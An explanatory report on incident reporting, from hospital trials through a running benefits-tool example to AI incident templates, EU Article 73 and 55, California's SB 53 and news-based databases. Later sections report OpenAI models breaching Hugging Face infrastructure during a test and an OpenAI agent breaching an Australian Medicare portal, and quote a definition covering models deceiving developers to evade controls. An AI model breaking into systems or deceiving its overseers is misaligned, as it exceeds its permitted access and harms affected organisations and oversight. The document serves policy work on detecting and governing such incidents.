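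On that ward, nurses had chosen to focus on mistakes made while using the medicine-dispensing machine. Reports involving the machine fell from 18 to 8, despite repeated reminders. The researchers suspect that nurses told the investigators about problems in person instead of writing them down. Interruptions at the machine were also so common that nurses saw them as a normal part of the job. The reports did not become more informative. Nurses mentioned 53 contributing factors in the earlier 48 reports and 39 in the later 41, although the time they said they spent on a report rose from 10 minutes to 15.5.

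Short interviews revealed far more about the problem than incident reports did. The investigation identified 21 contributing factors, of which 17 came only from interviews and one came only from an incident report. The nurses' interviews took 10 to 15 minutes each, and nurses said more when two or three were interviewed together. The ward then put a "quiet zone" sign on the machine and postponed non-urgent phone calls during the morning medicine round. The researchers did not measure whether these changes reduced errors.

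A larger trial, described in *Comparing the Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Berdahl, Henreid and colleagues, 2023), should provide better evidence. The researchers randomly assigned 20 nursing units at Cedars-Sinai, with about 1,980 nurses, to use the SAFE Loop or continue as usual. They first sorted the units into groups of four similar ones so that intensive care units, for example, would not all end up in the same arm of the trial. The ten SAFE Loop units start in two waves of six months each.

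The two main outcomes are how often nurses report the chosen problem and how many contributing factors they describe. Neither measures whether patients are safer, so the researchers will also search the records of 1,520 randomly chosen hospital stays for medication errors, whether or not anyone reported them. This avoids relying on counts of reports, but the sample may be too small, with 380 stays in each group before the change and 380 after it. If the chosen problem occurred in 5% of stays on the ordinary units and the SAFE Loop halved that, the expected numbers would be about 19 cases and 9 or 10 cases, a difference that would not be statistically significant.

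The researchers planned to finish the trial by July 2025, according to BiotechHunter's copy of its registration, *Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*. Seferian and colleagues (2026) published the two early tests in a medical journal in March, but the trial's results do not seem to have appeared yet.

The benefits office can try the easiest part without waiting for them. Its manager could ask caseworkers to choose one recurring problem with the tool. Someone other than their supervisor should then talk to them in pairs for 15 minutes. Seferian and colleagues suspect that many nurses were more open with neutral outsiders than they would have been in a written report to their managers.

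### When the person deciding never sees the harm

Removing the benefits caseworker's fear of blame will not help her report an error that she doesn't know about. A nurse who gives the wrong medicine is often still nearby when the patient reacts, but the caseworker may never hear of a claimant again after stopping a payment. Even hospital staff overlook a lot of harm at the bedside. In the US review, hospitals attributed 20% of the missed events to staff being unable to distinguish the harm from the patient's illness. The caseworker has less to go on, because a wrongly stopped payment looks the same on her screen as a rightly stopped one.

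The office therefore needs reports from people who do see the harm, such as claimants, landlords and the staff who handle appeals. ASRS accepts reports from anyone, whereas patients generally cannot file reports in hospital systems, as Stavropoulou and colleagues note. But claimants will report only one kind of error. Suppose the office wrongly stops 80 payments in a month and wrongly continues 120. If 30% of the first group complain and somebody reports 1% of the second, the office will receive 24 reports of wrongly stopped payments and about one of a wrongly continued payment. A manager who relied on those reports would conclude that the tool is far too strict, when most of its errors are wrongly continued payments. Only re-checking a random sample of both kinds of decision would reveal this.

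Reports are also harder to keep confidential in one office than in a national system. If 15 caseworkers share a room, a description of an unusual case may identify whoever handled it. Several councils could share an independent receiver for reports, which could also warn every office that uses a tool about problems with it. The tool's supplier would be a poor choice, since it has a reason to blame the users, as Fujitsu did when subpostmasters reported phantom sales.

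The benefits office has one advantage over a hospital, which is that it can search its payroll data for other double payslips, including those no caseworker noticed. A hospital that learns of one interrupted nurse cannot look up every other interruption.

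## Incident reporting for AI systems

If a benefits tool stops payments in one council because of double payslips, it could be doing the same in every council that uses it. An incident report has to reach the tool's supplier or a regulator to help the other councils. It also has to include details that a colleague would already know, such as which version of the tool the office uses.

Organisations have not agreed on a form for such reports, or even on what an AI incident is. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD counts only events that did. If a caseworker spotted the double payslip before the rent fell due, her report would meet the database's definition but not the OECD's.

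### A report on the stopped payment

Sidhu and colleagues also propose a template. The table shows some of its fields, filled in for the payment that the benefits office wrongly stopped on 3 March.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Report type | Initial |
| Start date | 3 March 2026 (known) |
| Detection date | 14 April 2026 (known) |
| End date | Unknown; payroll data not yet corrected |
| What the system did | Added two versions of a payslip together and recommended "stop payment" |
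| Model and version | Benefits tool 2.3 |
| Known limitations | Back pay and corrected payslips can inflate income |
| Nature of impact | Six weeks of rent arrears; warning letter from the landlord |
| Type of harm | Financial |
| Non-users affected | At least 1; total unknown |
| Suspected factors | Data issue; user behaviour |

The office can mark a date or figure as "estimated" or "unknown", so it can send a first report before it finishes investigating. The receiving body gives the report a reference number, which links it to later reports on the same incident.

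The end date is the day the system returned to normal. In the benefits case, the finance team was due to pay the arrears by 16 April, and the data manager had until 30 April to correct the payroll data. Readers need both dates because the claimant went without money until the arrears were paid, and other claimants were at risk until the data was corrected.

The claimant counts as a non-user because only the caseworker used the tool. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's draft form focuses narrowly on users in its questions about who was harmed. If a form covered only users, the report would record no harm from the double payslip.

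The template suits AI systems in general, but has no separate fields for the human part of a decision. A benefits office should add fields for what the caseworker saw and did, who first noticed the mistake, and what the office has done to repair it. The template also needs a rule for counting incidents. If the same fault affected 200 claimants, one office might file a single report and another might file 200, which would make their incident counts impossible to compare.

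*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting forms from AI developers, security organisations and public databases. The shortest, one of OpenAI's, has seven fields, and the longest has 53. Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously. Four accept reports only about the systems of the company that runs the form, so a caseworker could not use them to report a problem with a tool from a small supplier.

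Long forms discourage people from reporting, but short ones often omit information the recipient needs. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know a model's version and whether someone reached it through a website, another company's product or a direct software connection. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to free text. The researchers therefore built a form with up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory, in which earlier answers determine later questions. For example, it asks about malicious users only if someone could misuse the flaw. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, and their comments led to changes such as adding "unknown" as an answer. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

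### Fields that only logs can fill

A caseworker who can describe the harm usually can't explain why the software went wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent, including the standing instructions they gave it. Contextual factors come from the particular task, the tools available and the information the agent received. Cognitive errors are failures such as overlooking or misinterpreting a fact. The term describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply that it thinks like a person.

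If an agent had handled the claimant's case, each of these causes would have led to the same wrongly stopped payment, but an investigator would need a different record to recognise each one.

| Possible cause | Group | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's standing instructions did not mention corrected payslips | System | Standing instructions in force on 3 March |
| An update changed how the software adds up income | System | Version number and log of changes |
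| The payslip service returned an error, and the agent relied on payroll data | Contextual | Messages between the agent and the service |
| The agent received both payslips and treated them as pay from two jobs | Cognitive | Data received, and the agent's written reasoning |

The supplier may hold most of these records and may delete them before anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. The claimant telephoned after 42 days, so under that policy the evidence would have been deleted 12 days earlier. Some business customers arrange for a developer to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if someone needs to investigate. They also suggest longer storage where mistakes are more likely or more serious, for example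 when an agent helps people make financial decisions.

Complete logs contain private information, so they do not belong in a widely read report. Ezell and colleagues propose that the report include a redacted version and the developer give investigators the full logs on request. Public information alone is often not detailed enough to investigate an incident. When Microsoft repaired a security flaw in its Copilot assistant in 2025, the public notices described what had happened but left out the details outsiders would have needed to work out why the assistant had failed or whether the repair was adequate.

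Logs cannot replace reports from people, either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automatic monitors the rest. A monitor would have been even less likely to detect the problem with the stopped payment, because the software had run normally and given a plausible answer.

### What Article 73 requires

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to report any "serious incident" to the authorities of the country where it happened. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the current wording of this duty. If the same company makes both the system and the general-purpose AI model underneath it, the report goes to the EU's AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

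An incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as the power supply
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it has established that the AI system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. In any case, it must report within 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a serious incident that also breaks EU law across several countries, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for everything else. These limits run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If the facts are still unclear, the provider can send an incomplete report first.

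The provider then has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. A benefits office would similarly be wise to copy its payroll data before correcting them, because the correction could destroy the only evidence of the double payslip.

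The deployer's main task is to report an incident immediately to the provider, then to any importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to the deployer. A small council could then have to investigate software whose code it has never seen. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

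The European Commission was supposed to issue its guidance on serious AI incidents by 2 August 2025. It published a draft that September and invited comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). A final version does not seem to have appeared yet. Spain's AI regulator has meanwhile written its own reporting guide, which Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance* describes.

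It is slightly unclear whether Article 73 already applies. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement of the EU's high-risk rules covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, but the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Until those apply, it is hard to see which systems a provider would have to report on. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* treats incident reporting as part of the delayed regime, which is the more natural reading.

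### Why one stopped payment falls below the line

If the benefits office had been in the EU and the high-risk rules had applied in April 2026, its tool would probably have been high-risk, since Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* lists access to essential public services among the areas covered. The double payslip would have counted as an incident or malfunction, because the Commission's examples include misclassifications.

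The next condition is that the tool caused the harm, directly or indirectly. One of the Commission's examples of an indirect cause is a bank that denies a loan because an AI system has wrongly labelled the applicant unreliable. The supplier would have a weak defence in arguing that the caseworker should have opened the payslips. The draft excludes incidents that result from users' unexpected errors, but this error was hardly unexpected, because automation bias is well known and the manager had written down a safeguard against this mistake.

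The payment fails the last step of the test, which is the seriousness of the harm. Nobody died or became seriously ill, and no infrastructure failed. Rent arrears are a financial loss, whereas the draft's test for harm to property is mainly whether something has become unusable. The remaining category is fundamental rights, where the European Commission wants reports only of breaches that significantly interfere with those rights "on a large scale". Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender, a credit system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of particular ethnic backgrounds. A single mistake in adding up someone's pay is hardly comparable. The applicant who was wrongly denied a loan would presumably not qualify either, even though the draft uses that case to illustrate causation.

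The answer could change when the data manager re-checks the "stop" decisions made since January. The office may have a serious incident if the fault has affected thousands of claimants, or if it has mainly affected people from one ethnic group because they work for employers that often reissue payslips. The draft gives no number for "large scale". It is also unclear when the 15 days would start. If they start from the claimant's call on 14 April, the deadline would be 29 April, a day before the data manager is due to finish. If they start from the day she finishes, it would be 15 May.

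The office can therefore tell whether it has reached the threshold only if it already records and counts its small errors. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) raises a related objection, that the draft assumes each incident is a single occurrence involving a single system. It cites German petrol prices, which rose when companies' pricing algorithms reacted to one another without any explicit agreement. Something similar could happen with benefits if an employer's AI issued a duplicate payslip and the council's AI counted it twice. Each supplier might truthfully report that its own system had worked as designed.

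The Commission reasonably argues that without the high threshold, authorities would receive many reports that require no action. But an office should not use the legal definition to decide what its own staff should report, because under that definition the caseworker would have had no reason to mention the double payslip to anyone.

### Separate rules for the most capable models

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems with particular high-risk uses. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots and agents, to track, document and report serious incidents involving models with "systemic risk". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and made clear that sending one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

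California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers of "frontier" models, the most advanced ones. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event. Two of them, unauthorised access to a model's internal parameters and loss of control over a model, count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. Because the fourth can include events that have not yet harmed anyone, the definition is broader than the EU's in that respect.

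| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | National authorities or the AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| EU Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |

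Under California's SB 53, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York has since adopted California's definition of an incident for its own law. That definition would not cover a wrongly stopped housing payment, even if the benefits tool ran on a frontier model.

### The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches

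In July 2026, OpenAI's models breached part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, during one of OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly and told the EU's AI Office, according to Bastians and Herbosch (2026) in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. They consider the breach reportable under the EU AI Act but warn that future ones may not be.

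Californian officials said that the same breach did not meet their state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. Judging by the wording of SB 53, this may be because the part of the definition covering loss of control applies only when someone is injured, even if the model breaks into another company's systems.

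Other developers could learn something from the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, both published accounts of it. GovAI says that voluntary investigations into some of this year's incidents, including this one, produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because of their limited scope. The EU rules would not have filled that gap, because they do not require an independent investigation or require developers to share what they learn with other developers.

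In the other case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A reporting threshold based on injury or large-scale harm would probably have excluded the breach, but the government clearly thought it should have been told.

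A delay of at least two months can have two causes. The developer may know about a breach and say nothing, in which case a 15-day limit would help. Or it may not have noticed or understood the breach, in which case the 15-day period never starts and the developer needs better monitoring. A developer and a regulator could also disagree about when the company became aware, if an engineer saw a warning sign weeks before anyone understood it. A report should therefore give both the date someone first saw a warning sign and the date the organisation recognised the incident.

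The rules also send reports to regulators, who may not be the people who most need a warning. A report to Brussels or California might not have reached the Australian officials who ran the portal. For the same reason, a council that reports a double payslip to its national authority should also tell the other councils that use the tool.

### Compulsory and voluntary reports

GovAI argues that the public has learned of recent AI incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies, government evaluators and organisations that AI agents had breached. None became public through the reporting rules that several jurisdictions already have. A company has good reasons to keep quiet about an embarrassing failure, so voluntary reporting will probably miss some of the worst cases.

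GovAI therefore wants compulsory reporting to include near misses, and incidents during a model's training, testing or internal use by its developer. For sufficiently serious cases, it recommends an independent investigation. Article 73 leaves the investigation to the provider, which may not want to find a fault that exposes it to lawsuits. The Post Office was in a similar position when it reviewed Horizon in 2010 and called the system robust. GovAI also recommends specifying what data developers must preserve, and checking that they carry out their plans to fix what went wrong. Such checks would address the weakest step in hospital reporting, where many reports never lead to a change.

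The main argument for a narrow duty is that someone has to read the reports. Suppose 1,000 benefits offices each find four wrong decisions a month in their logs. If they had to report every one, an authority would receive 4,000 reports a month. At two hours each, these would take 8,000 hours, or the work of about 50 full-time employees, and reports of serious harm might wait behind trivial ones. Requiring each office to send a quarterly count of its errors by cause would take less work, and the counts could still show that double payslips were a problem across the country.

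Confidentiality also has practical purposes. A report may describe a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed, and Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of such reports would attract attackers. People may also be more candid if the recipient cannot punish them, which is why the FAA asked NASA to receive pilots' reports.

Making reports compulsory does not ensure that anyone sends them. US hospitals, for instance, failed to report most of the recorded events they were required to. A duty to report near misses would be even harder to enforce, because often nobody outside the organisation knows that anything happened. If reporting also brings a risk of punishment, staff can avoid reporting an event by deciding that it was not a near miss.

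GovAI seems aware of this problem, since it also recommends trying out "safe harbor" arrangements that protect people who report early and candidly. In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a mixed system with compulsory reports for defined incidents, voluntary reports for others, an easy way for the public to report, and an independent board to investigate significant cases. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which draws on nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries, also treats thresholds for compulsory reporting and voluntary channels as parts of one design.

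A mixed system is the most convincing option, although its supporters have taken the idea from other industries and have not tested it on AI. The Hugging Face and Medicare cases suggest that compulsory reporting should also cover any unauthorised entry by an AI system into another organisation's computers, whether or not it injures anyone. Such events are serious, easy to define and probably rare enough for a regulator to investigate. Near misses inside a benefits office meet none of these criteria, so a confidential voluntary channel would suit them better.

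### What news-based databases leave out

While official reporting develops, researchers rely on public databases. Ezell and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor take their cases largely from news articles. The AI Incident Database also accepts reports from the public, but the contents of both depend largely on what journalists find interesting and can discover.

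Incident databases built from news reports can badly misrepresent how common each kind of failure is. Suppose that in one year, well-known chatbots give 10 offensive answers and benefits tools wrongly stop 1,000 payments. If newspapers cover five of the offensive answers and two of the stopped payments, chatbots will account for 71% of the database entries but only about 1% of the actual incidents.

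Trends are just as hard to interpret. The number of entries may rise because AI is causing more harm, because more people use it, or because more journalists write about it. The AI Incident Database has a leaderboard to encourage people to submit cases, so a few keen contributors could affect the total. Entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. A scheme like Robodebt, which wrongly took money from 381,000 people, could count as one incident, and so could a single offensive answer.

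News articles rarely contain the prompts, logs or version numbers that would explain a failure. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after a misread stop sign. A database without such details might classify both as collisions with the same technical cause, and an engineer trying to prevent a third would not know which part to repair.

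The databases are still useful for finding out what can go wrong. A benefits manager who read a single well-described case of double payslips at another council could test for them before launching her own tool. But she should not use the number of entries to decide which risks are most common.

Nobody seems to have shown that reporting AI incidents makes them less likely to recur. Sidhu and colleagues, who survey the field, cite studies that look for patterns in databases or analyse the causes of incidents, but none that measures whether the same failures became rarer. They note that collecting information does not reduce risk by itself.

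A supplier with 40 council customers could test this by adding councils to a shared reporting system in random order over a year. Independent reviewers would re-check a sample of decisions at every council and count how often a fault already reported by one council occurred at another. The supplier would have to release updates to the tool to all 40 councils at the same time. Otherwise the double payslip might disappear from some councils because they had a newer version, and the improvement would be wrongly attributed to the reporting system.
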